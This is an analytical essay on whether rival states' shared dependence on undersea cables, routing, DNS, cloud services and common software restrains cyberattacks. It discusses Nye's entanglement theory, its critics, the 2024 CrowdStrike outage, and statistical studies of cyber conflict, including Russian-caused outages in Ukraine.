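# Does mutual dependence on shared digital infrastructure restrain AI-enabled attacks between rivals?

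## What rivals share online, and what restraint would look like

Rival states share the Internet, a collection of separately run networks that pass data to one another. American and Chinese companies send traffic over some of the same undersea cables and run much of the same software, while both governments employ people to break into foreign computers. Some scholars of international relations think a state that could disable a rival's networks would often hold back because it uses those networks itself. They use the term entanglement for mutual dependence so close that a successful attack also hurts the attacker, even if the victim never strikes back. AI systems can now carry out much of an attack without a person approving each step, so it also matters whether any such caution still applies when software makes those decisions.

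The Internet has layers, though, and rivals share more of some layers than of others.

### Cables, networks, names, clouds and software

Undersea cables are the bottom layer of this shared infrastructure. They carry more than 99 per cent of the world's data traffic, according to *International Advisory Body approves landmark report to strengthen submarine cable resilience* (2026), a statement from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies. The figure makes most sense for traffic between countries, since a message from one Chicago office to another need not cross the sea. Burdette (2026), in *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?*, counted 607 cable systems in service, 14 of them across the Atlantic.

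Some of these cables join rivals directly. The Trans-Pacific Express connects mainland China with the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, and its six original investors included China Netcom, China Telecom and China Unicom, according to Verizon's *Next-Generation Trans-Pacific Express Submarine Cable System Is Ready for Service*. American regulators have since kept newer cables from linking the two countries directly. Stronge (2023), in *Has Geopolitical Conflict Between China and the U.S. Caused Their Networks to Disconnect?*, described three projects with planned landings in Hong Kong that Washington blocked or forced to change. He also found that the older cables were still in use and that many indirect routes ran through Japan, the Philippines or Singapore. He concluded that overall connectivity between the two countries had not suffered.

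Tens of thousands of networks run over the cables, each managed separately by an organization such as an Internet provider, a university or a large company. Oppenheimer (2025), in *Digital Interdependence and Power Politics*, compares each network to a post office, which has a list of the addresses in its own district and, for letters going elsewhere, needs only a record of which office serves each address. The operators settle among themselves who will carry whose traffic. Two networks of similar size usually exchange traffic free of charge, while a small one pays a large one, and 99.5 per cent of these agreements are made without a contract. Since each network reaches most of the world through others, a dispute between two operators can cut connections for many others. In March 2008 the American network Cogent and the Swedish network Telia stopped exchanging traffic, and large parts of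 the Scandinavian and American Internet could no longer reach each other.

Even North Korea gets its connection through China and Russia. Oppenheimer shows that governments have mostly kept these links out of their disputes. The United States lets American companies exchange traffic with Cuba's state telephone company, and the European Union clarified in June 2022 that its sanctions on Russia did not cover money that European operators strictly need to provide communications services.

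That habit may be weakening in the United States. In April 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, voted to advance new restrictions on Chinese carriers. It was also considering whether to stop American carriers from connecting with them, according to TelecomTV's *FCC votes for further crackdown on Chinese telcos and tech*. The American wireless industry's trade group replied that broad bans could end up "effectively walling us off from parts of the world" (Broadband Breakfast, *Trade Groups Don’t Want Broad Interconnection Ban for Chinese Firms*, 2026). China Unicom's American subsidiary argued that Chinese carriers are the main gateways for traffic between the two countries (Qi, *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections*, 2026). Both objectors have business to lose, but they are right that an operator that refuses to connect with a large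 neighbour loses routes of its own. In November the FCC did bar the three big Chinese carriers from direct access to American phone numbers (Mack, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, 2026), but that rule does not cover Internet routing.

The domain name system translates the names people type into the numbers machines use to locate each other. To find a website, a computer queries a chain of servers, starting from a root that lists who runs each ending, such as .com, .cn or .ru. Rivals rely on the same root, so the same address normally leads to the same place in Moscow and in Boston.

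Companies that use cloud services rent computing power and keep their data and programs in data centres owned by a firm such as Amazon, Microsoft or Alibaba. In 2023 TeleGeography, a telecoms research firm, found that American and Chinese cloud providers were still present in both countries.

Rivals also share software, both commercial and open-source, the latter being code that anyone may read, copy and build into other products. Windows made up about 87 per cent of personal computer shipments in mainland China in 2023, a higher share than in the rest of the world, according to figures in NBC Chicago's *Here’s why China was largely unaffected by Friday’s IT outage* (2024). The open-source system Linux runs servers in China, Russia and the United States. A government that discovers a flaw in such a program can use it to break into its rival's computers, but its own computers have the same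 flaw.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

An accident on 19 July 2024 gave a fairly good measure of how far one fault in common software can spread. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. The company regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new threats. One of that day's files for Windows machines contained an extra input for which the program had no rule, and the machines crashed. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, Meyers (2024) told a committee of the US Congress on the company's behalf that its checks had missed the mismatch because nothing like it had happened before. He said that no foreign attacker was involved and that about 99 per cent of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

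Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. The disruption was disproportionately large because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Delta Air Lines cancelled around a quarter of its flights over the weekend, according to OAG's *CrowdStrike Travel Chaos* (2024). The fault also reached American federal agencies, including CISA, which helps defend civilian government networks, as a questioner pointed out in the hearing excerpts in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024).

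The CrowdStrike outage barely affected China. The BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown* reports that hardly anyone there uses CrowdStrike, since few Chinese organisations will buy from an American firm that has spoken openly about cyber threats from Beijing. The disruption was mainly at foreign companies, including Sheraton, Marriott and Hyatt hotels, where some guests could not check in. Feng reports in *CrowdStrike-Microsoft outage* that the Chinese security company QAX put the number of affected installations in the country at "tens of thousands", which is at most a little over one per cent of the world total. QAX sells a domestic alternative and benefits from the comparison, but OAG also found that China's major airlines cancelled flights at close to their usual rate.

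The BBC offers a second reason, that China relies less on Microsoft and that a local partner, 21Vianet, runs Microsoft's services there separately from the global system. This reason is weaker, because Windows dominates Chinese desktops and NBC Chicago reported that nobody could yet tell whether the local arrangement had made a difference. The machines that crashed were Windows machines running Falcon, which most Windows machines in China did not have.

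Russia also escaped the outage. CrowdStrike had no known customers there, and Western suppliers had been cutting back since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Reuters' *Sanctioned Russia emerges unscathed in global IT outage* (2024) quotes Eldar Murtazin, an IT expert who thought a number of Russian companies would have suffered if it had happened three or four years earlier. Dependence on shared infrastructure can therefore shrink within a few years, and governments can reduce it deliberately. In January 2026 China reportedly told domestic companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Firms React to China’s Reported Software Ban*.

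Knowing that both sides use Windows is therefore not enough to predict restraint. If the July update had been a weapon, China or Russia could have used it and lost very few of its own machines, though it might still have suffered from lost trade and stranded travellers. An accident hits whoever uses the faulty product, whereas an attacker can look for a product that its victim uses and it does not.

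### Kinds of operation, and who was behind them

News reports use the word "attack" for almost anything hostile that happens on a computer. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in his 2017 article *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, separates operations that copy confidential information from operations that disrupt or destroy, and notes that the copying kind is far more common. For the question of restraint a finer division helps:

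- Espionage takes information and leaves the network running. The spy usually wants it to keep running.
- Prepositioning means gaining hidden access to a rival's systems in peacetime so as to be able to disrupt them later. Nye cites press reports, based on unnamed intelligence and military sources, that Russia and China had placed code in the American electricity system that could take down large parts of a grid.
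- Temporary disruption stops a service for a while. In 2007 floods of junk traffic disrupted Estonia's access to the Internet for several weeks. In December 2015 malware interrupted the power supply of some 225,000 users in Ukraine for three to six hours.
- Destruction leaves lasting damage to data or machinery. The Stuxnet virus, which most observers attribute to the United States and Israel, led to the loss of more than 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges.

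Espionage and prepositioning can begin with the same foothold, and Nye points out that a defender who finds malicious code sometimes cannot tell which of the two it is for. When a state prepositions by gaining hidden access throughout a rival's power grid, it has not attacked the grid, but it has not exactly shown restraint either.

Attribution means finding out who was behind an operation. Attackers send their traffic through servers in several countries, use proxies and plant false clues, and even an investigator who finds the right machine may not know who gave the order. First guesses can be wrong. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, until the US Justice Department in 2015 identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. But Nye thinks the problem is easy to exaggerate. He calls attribution "a matter of degree" and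 argues that governments often know enough to act, because their intelligence agencies have sources beyond the network traffic. Convincing the public is harder, since publishing good evidence may reveal how the government got it. After the attack on Sony Pictures in 2014, many technical experts doubted Washington's case against North Korea, and the doubts eased only after a leak suggested that American spies had been inside North Korean networks.

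Difficulty in identifying attackers greatly weakens threats of punishment, because a victim cannot retaliate against an attacker it has not identified. It has little effect on blowback, the part of the damage that falls on the attacker itself. If an attack brings down a network that the attacker needs, the attacker loses the network whether or not anyone learns who did it. Nye therefore treats attribution as a minor issue for entanglement, and this is a large part of the idea's appeal.

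### Restraint, and the other reasons for quiet

Restraint means not carrying out, or deliberately limiting, an attack that one is able to make. It is hard to observe because states keep their abilities secret, and a state that never had a working way into a power grid shows no restraint by not attacking it. A deliberately limited attack can also look just like an incompetent one. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, whom Nye quotes, observe that a minor power cut could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much bigger or an accident during reconnaissance. Poor attribution adds to the difficulty, since a state whose attacks nobody traces will look more restrained than it is.

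In 2012 the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, warned that attackers could shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. When Nye wrote, nobody had. He asked whether this meant that deterrence had worked, and cautioned that an answer for any particular case takes a careful reconstruction of what would otherwise have happened. Dependence on common systems is one candidate. International norms are another, and at least five more explanations compete with them:

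- Fear of retaliation. The victim may hit back, and not necessarily through computers: American policy reserves the right to respond by diplomatic, economic or military means. If this is what holds states back, they should be careful with strong opponents whether or not they share any infrastructure with them.
- Good defences. Nobody gains much from an attack that fails or that the victim repairs in an afternoon. Nye believes good defences can stop most unskilled attackers, but he expects at least some operations by a major power's military or intelligence agencies to get through. This explanation should leave traces, in the form of failed attempts.
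- Technical difficulty. The victim may fix the flaw before the attacker can use it, and the attacker rarely has a full map of the target. It cannot be sure when an attack will work, how long the effects will last or how far they will reach. This explanation is hard to separate from shared dependence, since an attacker who cannot predict how far the damage will spread also has more reason to fear that some of it will come home.
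- Preference for spying. Access that yields secrets every week is worth keeping, and a noisy attack tends to give it away.
- Lack of motive. Most governments on most days have no reason to black out another country. If that is all there is to it, the quiet should end when a serious crisis begins.

Several of these explanations can be true of the same government at once, so an absence of attacks is very weak evidence for any one of them. Better evidence for shared dependence would be a case where an attacker with proven ability, in an active dispute with a victim too weak to retaliate, hits systems only the victim uses and avoids those it uses itself. Limits that the attacker writes into its code would also be some evidence, because outside analysts can read them, although an attacker who only wanted to stay hidden might write some of the same limits.

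## How dependence is supposed to hold an attacker back

Most scholarly argument about entanglement responds to a 2017 article by Nye, a professor at Harvard. He wrote it to counter the Cold War habit of equating deterrence with massive nuclear retaliation. People who thought this way saw that nobody could threaten an unidentified hacker with such retaliation, and gave up on deterrence online. Nye returned to a wider meaning, in which a state deters someone by making them believe that an action will leave them worse off, for whatever reason. Some theorists would rather keep the word for threats and defences. Nye regards this as mainly a disagreement about terms and often writes "dissuasion" instead.

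### Four ways to dissuade an attacker

Nye's article describes four means of dissuasion. Punishment means retaliating after an attack. Denial means using good defences to reduce what the attacker can gain. Norms work through reputation, which suffers when a state breaks a rule that other governments take seriously. Entanglement means that an attack would also harm the attacker's own interests, so it can restrain a government that fears neither strong defences nor retaliation.

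Unlike punishment, entanglement does not depend on attribution. Norms do to some degree, since a state loses no reputation over an attack that nobody connects with it. Nye (2011) made this point about entanglement in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, using the case of "false flag" attacks, in which the attacker plants clues that incriminate someone else. If China severely damaged the American economy and successfully blamed another country, China would still suffer from the damage. Nye considered this a real change from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union depended on each other only militarily.

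Some dependence is between two particular states. If China blacked out the American power grid, the damage to the American economy would also hurt China, even if every Chinese computer kept working. Two states that expect to keep dealing with each other also have to consider how an attack would affect their future relations. Nye refers here to Robert Axelrod's work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other in a single round, but both can do better by cooperating if they play repeatedly.

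States also depend on the system as a whole. If a country's growth relies on the Internet, its government has an interest in keeping the Internet intact, no matter who is attacked.

These two forms of dependence should protect different things. China's trade with the United States gives it a reason to spare American power stations, but not those of a country it hardly trades with. Its reliance on the Internet gives it a reason to spare cables, routing and the domain name system everywhere. That reliance does not protect a hospital that could be shut down without disrupting connections abroad.

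Nye's main example comes from finance rather than computing. In 2009, he writes, the People's Liberation Army urged the Chinese government to sell part of its huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out that this would impose large costs on China, and the government sided with the bank. (His 2011 article links the episode to an arms sale in 2010.) If Nye is right about the motives, the Chinese government held back from hurting a rival because of what it would lose itself.

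But China's dollar holdings were an easy case. The central bank knew how many dollars China held, could estimate what a sale would do to their value, and had a say in the decision. A military unit that plans a secret operation against a foreign network may give no comparable institution a say, and nobody can look up how far the damage will spread.

Nye traces the idea to *Power and Interdependence*, the 1977 book he wrote with Robert Keohane. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) summarise the tradition that grew out of it in *Weaponised interdependence*. Keohane and Nye described a world in which companies and other organisations matter alongside states, no single issue always comes first, and force is of little use. They recognised that a country could be open to pressure if it imported something from one supplier and had no substitute. But liberal scholars mostly stressed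 that dependence made both sides vulnerable, and Keohane and Nye expected lopsided networks to even out over time. The concept of entanglement applies that expectation to computer networks.

### The argument as an inequality

Nye gives no formula, but his argument fits in one line. A state that weighs costs and benefits attacks only if

G > R + N + s × D

G is the gain the attacker expects, R is the retaliation it expects, and N is the harm to its reputation. D is the total damage the attack does to everyone, and s is the share of that damage that falls on the attacker, so s × D is the blowback.

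Denial lowers G. If defences leave an attack a one-in-three chance of succeeding, G is a third of the value of the prize. R and N both depend on attribution, so a punishment of 30 with a one-in-ten chance of being imposed counts as 3. Secrecy does not reduce blowback in this way, because blowback can harm the attacker even if nobody identifies them.

The numbers in the following table are invented to show how the terms interact. The broad attack targets a cloud service that much of the world uses, and the narrow attack targets a single power company that runs its own machines.

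| Attacker and attack | Gain (G) | Retaliation and reputation (R + N) | Total damage (D) | Attacker's share (s) | Blowback (s × D) | Total cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stake state, broad attack | 15 | 4 | 200 | 10% | 20 | 24 | No |
| Low-stake state, broad attack | 15 | 4 | 200 | 1% | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| High-stake state, narrow attack | 10 | 4 | 30 | 2% | 0.6 | 4.6 | Yes |

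In the first row, blowback deters the high-stake state. Without it, the attack would cost 4 and bring in 15. Even if the state were certain that nobody would trace the attack, the cost would only fall from 24 to 20, which is still more than the gain. The low-stake state attacks (Nye's own example of such a state is North Korea). With these figures, the cost equals the gain at a share of 5.5 per cent, where blowback comes to 11 and the total cost to 15.

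The bottom row is a problem for Nye's argument. A state that would not attack the cloud service still benefits from attacking the power company, because it keeps two-thirds of the gain and avoids nearly all the blowback. Nye concedes that precise attacks on minor economic targets "might not produce much direct blowback", but he answers that the Internet's growing importance to the economy may give states a more general reason for restraint. That is a much weaker claim, because an outage at one power company does not harm the Internet.

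### Five conditions

Blowback restrains a state, as in the top row, only if five conditions hold. Each follows from part of the inequality or from the assumption that someone has calculated whether the inequality is satisfied and acts on the result.

- Return: enough of the damage comes back to the attacker. If s is close to zero, even an enormous D restrains nobody. The CrowdStrike failure would have met this condition very badly as a Chinese or Russian weapon.
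- Foresight: the attacker expects the damage to come back. A decision rests on estimates of s and D made beforehand, and a state that guesses too low will attack and regret it.
- Concern: the person who decides minds the loss. A ruler can shrug off damage that falls on exporters or ordinary Internet users.
- Control: the operation stays within the decision. If a unit exceeds its orders, or its code spreads further than planned, the leaders' careful arithmetic applied to some other attack.
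- No way round: the attacker cannot get the same gain, or most of it, without the blowback. The narrow attack in the table breaks this condition.

Nye thinks the Chinese leadership has good reason to worry about disrupting the Internet, because the Communist Party's legitimacy depends heavily on economic growth, which depends increasingly on the Internet. But some cyber units of the Chinese army may see the costs and risks of an attack differently from the country's economic agencies, and he suspects a similar difference in Iran between the Revolutionary Guards and the foreign ministry. How much dependence restrains an attack may therefore depend on which office approves it.

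Nye's 2011 article illustrates the problem of control with a nuclear-age example. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who led the American bomber force, told the deputy director of a civilian review that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. When the deputy director objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied, "It's my policy." Nye expected computers to make the problem worse. After detecting that hostile code was about to strike, a defender might have 300 milliseconds to disarm it. That leaves no time to ask anyone, so governments would have to write the rules in advance and let the system respond automatically.

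### Trading partners that went to war

Critics of the claim that commerce keeps the peace regularly point out that economic ties did not prevent war in 1914. Nye replies that most European leaders expected a short war with limited costs. He doubts that the German, Russian and Austro-Hungarian emperors would have chosen war if they had foreseen the loss of their thrones and the break-up of their empires. On this reading, the war did harm the leaders who chose it, but the harm did not deter them because they did not foresee it.

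This defence also weakens the case for restraint, because if three governments could misjudge a loss of that size, a cyber planner can surely misjudge a smaller and less familiar one. Nye himself writes that miscalculation and accident can undercut any type of deterrence. Uncertainty about how far the damage will spread may make a planner more careful, but it can also let an optimistic planner make whatever assumptions favour the attack.

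Pearl Harbor is a harder case for the theory than 1914. Japan traded with the United States and attacked it in 1941 anyway. Nye points to the American embargo on exports to Japan, which made the Japanese fear they would be strangled unless they took a risk. The inequality leaves this out because it assumes that things stay as they are if a state doesn't attack. If waiting also brings losses, the losses an attack might avert belong on the left-hand side with the gain. The more Japan needed American goods, the worse waiting looked once the supply stopped. Dependence therefore restrains a state only while its partner keeps supplying it, and cutting off the supply can make that dependence a reason to attack.

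The political scientist Robert Jervis raised a different doubt in the 1980s. He observed that people can be deterred by "figments of their imagination", and he called this self-deterrence. His example was Britain, where people feared that a world war would begin with Germany destroying London. If the blowback an attacker fears is also imaginary, entanglement restrains the attacker only by mistake. Nye answers that a state can also be right about its losses, and that restraint may then be a rational calculation of its interests.

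In the short run, a false fear of blowback restrains a government as well as a true one, but the restraint may not last as long. A government that wrongly expects blowback may lose its fear the first time somebody carries out such an attack and suffers none.

### Whether deterrence fits cyberspace at all

Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, thinks Nye is using the wrong framework. He replied to Nye's article in the same journal in autumn 2017, in a correspondence published as Harknett and Nye (2017), *Is Deterrence Possible in Cyberspace?* He had been scholar in residence at US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for cyber operations, until the end of 2016. Fifth Domain's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017) reports that he believed that summer that deterrence had not worked in cyberspace and most likely would not.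 He did not object to its goal, but he argued that strategies "must map to the realities of strategic environments" and that cyberspace does not lend itself to deterrence.

Harknett has described that environment in work with Michael Fischerkeller. Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, and Jervis summarise that work in a chapter of *Cyberspace and Instability* (Chesney, Shires and Smeets, 2023). In their summary, states compete below the level of armed conflict and design their operations to stay there. They have tacitly agreed on upper and lower limits because both sides want to avoid violence. American policy has moved in a similar direction. Since 2018 Cyber Command has followed a strategy called persistent engagement, under which it routinely uses its abilities to disrupt adversaries. An older strategy would have held those abilities in reserve as a threat.

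Most of this counts against punishment. A threat works only if the other side believes it, and daily intrusions that draw no serious response give reason to stop believing. Blowback does not depend on a threat. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, a review of Nye's article, insists that deterrence and dissuasion are different and connects entanglement with self-restraint. The same distinction answers part of a thesis by Jasper, who finds that entanglement, like retaliation and denial, lacks the capability, credibility and communication needed to change malicious actors' behaviour. Blowback does not have to be credible in the way a threat does. The objection about communication is fairer, since a state that does not know how much it depends on a system will not spare it.

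Harknett's account does show that entanglement can explain little about everyday intrusions. Stealing a file or breaking into a network does almost no damage to the intruder's own side, so the intruder has little reason to hold back. Nye's summary limits entanglement to major uses of force and major hostile acts short of force. The two could therefore agree about most of what happens online but disagree about why major attacks have not happened, because an interest in avoiding violence is closer to fear of retaliation than to fear of blowback.

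### When one side controls the hub

Farrell and Newman start from the same networks as Nye and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They cite his claim about entanglement as an example of the liberal view they reject. They argue that networks tend to grow more unequal, because newcomers want to connect to whoever already has the most connections and people join the service that others use. Companies build hubs in pursuit of efficiency, many of them in the United States, without meaning to give any government a weapon.

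A government with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. In finance, the United States could do both, as long as its allies agreed, because banks around the world arrange their transfers through a single messaging service, SWIFT. With the Internet, it could make American companies hand over information, but in 2019 it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand that other countries be cut off. The rules that American regulators were considering in 2026, which might stop American carriers from connecting with Chinese ones, would partly change that.

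Hubs are a serious problem for entanglement because they let a state avoid the blowback from an attack. A state that cuts one rival off from a payments network does great damage to the rival and little to itself, and the network keeps working for everyone else. When the Trump administration reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some that might have no presence in the United States, and European allies protested. The sanctions mattered because so much of the world's finance ran through America.

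A defender of Nye can reply that using a hub to coerce a rival is different from destroying the hub. A government that learns its rivals' secrets from traffic through American companies wants that traffic to continue. Uneven dependence may therefore make the state that controls the hub more cautious about destroying it but more willing to use it to pressure rivals.

The reply works less well for states at the edge. If they suffer from the pressure, they have a strong reason to build alternatives, and once those work, they have less to lose from damage to the original. Farrell and Newman expect this to be slow, because established networks are hard for any single user to leave. Challengers may also be able to use these networks as weapons. Stacie Goddard's chapter in Drezner, Farrell and Newman (2020), *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, is titled "How Interdependence Gives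 Revisionists Weapons for Change". A revisionist is a state that wants to alter the existing order.

### Calm times and crises

Nye limited his article mainly to peacetime and warned that self-restraint might work differently in a crisis or a war. Healey and Jervis try to say how. They accept that cyber operations have so far tended to calm disputes, because a leader who feels pressed to act can disrupt some computers and kill nobody. They call this pressure release, and they think it depends on the times. Three other mechanisms could replace it:

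- Under the mechanism they call Spark, rivals compete harder and harder online until an operation sets off a crisis, perhaps by mistake.
- In the case they call Bring Out the Big Guns, a crisis with some other cause makes governments readier to take risks online.
- An Escalation Inversion occurs when war already seems likely, and the features that made cyber operations a safe outlet tempt a state to use them early.

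The last of these matters most for shared dependence. A hidden way into an enemy's network may not last long, so a commander who expects war may feel pressure to use it before it is lost. Healey and Jervis compare this with Japan in 1941, whose navy had secret torpedoes that could run in shallow harbours and a reason to use them before the enemy found a counter. They also cite Jim Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, who calls the incentives to open a war with a significant attack in cyberspace and outer space "enormous". In Healey and Jervis's view, the incentive exists even if such an attack would not work as planned, as long as leaders believe it can.

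A crisis might weaken the restraint that blowback provides. In the table's invented numbers, the high-stake state faces blowback of 20 from a broad attack. Suppose it now expects a war within days, and expects to lose 15 of those 20 in the war anyway, as trade stops and cables go dead. Attacking first adds only 5. With 4 for retaliation and reputation, the losses from attacking come to 9, which is less than the gain of 15, so the state has reason to attack. It depends on the shared system as much as it did a week earlier, but it now expects to lose most of the benefits even if it doesn't attack first.

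Nye was less worried about a rush to strike first. A victim can repair its computers and retaliate with other weapons, so striking first may give an attacker little lasting advantage. He also cited the analyst Martin Libicki, who argued that a cyber attack has to come at exactly the right time, which need not be the start of a crisis.

Neither side had much evidence. In 2017 Nye could point to no full-scale cyberwar, and Healey and Jervis rely largely on analogy and expert judgement and call their conclusion preliminary. But Healey and Jervis are right about the limits of the record. The major powers built their cyber forces in the decades after 1991, when they were mostly at peace with one another for reasons unrelated to computers. Their long restraint in that period is weak evidence of how they would behave on the brink of war. Harknett and Fischerkeller accept a similar limit, since they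 confine their advice to competition short of armed conflict.

### Building dependence on purpose

Nye described the entanglement that already exists, while Aaron Brantly, a political scientist at Virginia Tech, wants states to create more. *Conceptualizing Cyber Deterrence by Entanglement* (Brantly, 2018) argues that threats and defences have had limited success in cyberspace. It proposes that states work towards technical dependence on each other, so that disrupting or degrading the other side's systems becomes undesirable. A cable that Chinese and foreign carriers pay for together, like the Trans-Pacific Express, might be an example of such dependence.

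The proposal assumes that all five conditions can be met by design, but some are easier to build than others. Engineers can design a shared system so that damage spreads back to the attacker, but they cannot make the attacker's ruler care about it. A shared cable also does not protect a power company that does not use it. Finally, the dependence would have to stay roughly equal. If one government had legal authority over the shared system, it would control the kind of hub that Farrell and Newman describe, and joining would be unwise for its partner.

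Brantly's plan also conflicts with ordinary good defence. Nye recommends resilience, the ability to keep going and recover after an attack. His examples include stockpiling spare transformers and teaching military crews to navigate by the stars in case satellite positioning fails. A country that does these things suffers less from attacks by others, but also from the blowback of its own attacks, so it has less reason to hold back. Every government would like to be able to manage without the shared infrastructure while its rivals still depend on it.

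The United States and China have recently moved to reduce their dependence on each other. The US government has blocked or altered cable projects that would have landed in Hong Kong, and the Chinese government has reportedly told Chinese companies to stop using American security software. Each government seems to regard dependence on the other as a danger to itself, whether or not it also restrains the other side.

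## Statistical studies of rival states

If shared dependence restrains attacks, rivals that depend heavily on each other should attack each other less than rivals that do not. An ideal test would measure how much infrastructure each pair of rivals shares and count the attacks between them. Political scientists have counted attacks for more than a decade, and a few have compared the counts with figures on trade, Internet access or military power. Others have measured the shared connections without counting attacks.

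### How often rivals attack each other

Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11*, gathered the publicly known cyber operations between rival states. They found 110 incidents (individual operations) and 45 disputes, each of which could include several incidents. Only 20 of 126 active rivalries involved any cyber conflict, and the operations did limited damage. Valeriano and Maness concluded that states were showing restraint.

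They attribute this largely to fear of retaliation and escalation. *The Dynamics of Restraint* (Herrmann, 2023), a Leiden University master's thesis that re-examines their theory, lists their reasons: the victim may hit back, the damage may spread to bystanders, and a severe operation may start a shooting war. Damage to bystanders is the reason closest to entanglement, but it counts as blowback only if the attacker is also hit. A count of attacks cannot show which of these fears mattered, because any of them could keep the number low.

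Most of the disputes were between states in the same region. Neighbours usually trade more with each other than distant countries do, so if anything, the states that depended on each other more also had more cyber conflict. But neighbours also have more to quarrel about, so dependence did not necessarily cause the conflict.

The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* introduces version 2.0 of the same researchers' dataset, enlarged to 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Espionage makes up 61 per cent of them and simple disruption 28 per cent. More serious attacks that degrade the target's systems make up 10.7 per cent, or about 46 incidents in 21 years. On a severity scale from one (probing a network) to ten (mass death), a few incidents reach five or six and none goes higher. Victims made concessions in only 2.8 per cent of cases, so another reason severe attacks are rare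 may be that governments do not expect to gain much from them.

Herrmann thinks the newer figures undermine the 2014 theory. Incidents at level four more than doubled between versions 1.5 and 2.0 of the dataset, to 115. But the dataset also grew, from 266 incidents to 433, so the share at level four rose from about 20 to 27 per cent. Some of that growth comes from extra years and a more thorough search, which found more American operations than earlier collections had. Herrmann accepts that states hold back, but attributes this to what cyber operations are good for, mainly controlling information and disrupting networks. On her account, a government that spies on a power company without switching it off may have wanted only the information.

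Fear of retaliation in kind also looks doubtful as the main explanation. Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen concluded from data for 2000 to 2016 that attacks "do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them" (*The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Cato Institute). But attackers may have kept their operations small to avoid provoking a response, in which case the data would show no retaliation even though fear of it was restraining them.

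Some of the 106 quiet rivalries may have been quiet because neither side had much ability to attack. In *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain*, a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, Craig (2020) compiled data on the cyber capabilities of 194 countries from 2000 to 2017. He distinguished the skills available to a government, such as programming talent, from the institutions it had built, such as a military unit for network operations. Comparing these with the record of incidents between rivals, he found that greater capability was associated with more attacks. This is compatible with the conclusion of William Akoto, a political scientist at American University, that states attack persistently only after paying large fixed costs and building a high level of technical and organisational ability (American University, *William Akoto, Cyber Conflict as Statecraft*, 2026).

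Craig also found that countries with dangerous rivals are more likely to build military cyber units. Hostility may therefore produce both the units and the attacks, so his result does not prove that a new unit makes a government more aggressive. His result still complicates any test of entanglement, because a country with many programmers and software companies is better able to attack, but its economy usually relies on computers, so it also has more to lose from damage to the Internet. A fair test would compare states that are equally able to attack but would suffer different amounts of harm from such damage.

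### Internet access and the choice of weapons

A country's level of Internet access is a rough measure of its stake in the network. Kostyuk and Gartzke (2024), in *Fighting in Cyberspace*, combined the incident dataset with a standard dataset of military disputes to see how access affects cyber and conventional conflict. They found that as access increases, a country takes part in more cyber conflict, as attacker or target, and in less conventional conflict.

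They call this indirect substitution because they did not find governments choosing a cyber operation in place of a military one. Their earlier *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion* (2022) reports that rivals between 2000 and 2010 mostly used the two independently. Finding a usable flaw in a network takes time, so cyber operations are hard to coordinate with an army's movements. The two also serve different purposes, since hacking is useful for stealing technology or swaying opinion but cannot occupy territory.

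Kostyuk and Gartzke explain the link through economic change. Land used to be the main source of wealth, and armies could seize it. Much of a modern economy's wealth lies in skills, finance and information, so governments that integrate their economies have less use for conquest and increasingly compete over information. Economic integration might therefore make war less likely and hacking more likely.

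This result is evidence against the view that dependence on the Internet discourages hostile activity there in general. It is weaker evidence against Nye's narrower claim about major attacks, because most of the incidents in the dataset are espionage, which causes almost no blowback. Greater access also gives a country more to steal and more ways to steal it, so total cyber conflict could rise with access even if highly connected states were becoming more careful about destructive attacks.

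Kostyuk, Lindsay and colleagues (2026) studied shared infrastructure more directly in *Strategic Interdependence*, examining when Russia cut Internet connections in wartime Ukraine and when it left them running. They reasoned that an army that cuts a shared network also loses the use of it. For example, Russian forces in Ukraine have navigated with Google Maps, and Russian intelligence needs a working network to spy on.

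The researchers examined 24 provinces and the city of Kyiv daily for 676 days, from the invasion in February 2022 to the end of 2023. They detected outages with a system that sends test signals to blocks of Internet addresses every ten minutes. They identified which outages Russia had caused mainly by using a tracker run by the campaign group Access Now, which draws on news reports, personal accounts and technical data.

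In contested provinces, the estimated chance of a Russian-caused outage on a given day was 4.44 per cent during Russia's mobile offensive, 1.95 per cent during the war of attrition along fixed fronts, and 0.45 per cent when Russia was defending against Ukrainian counter-offensives. In a separate comparison, the estimate was 6.8 per cent for contested provinces and 1 per cent for provinces under Ukrainian control. Kostyuk and colleagues argue that Russia spared the network where it was more useful for coordination, spying and propaganda.

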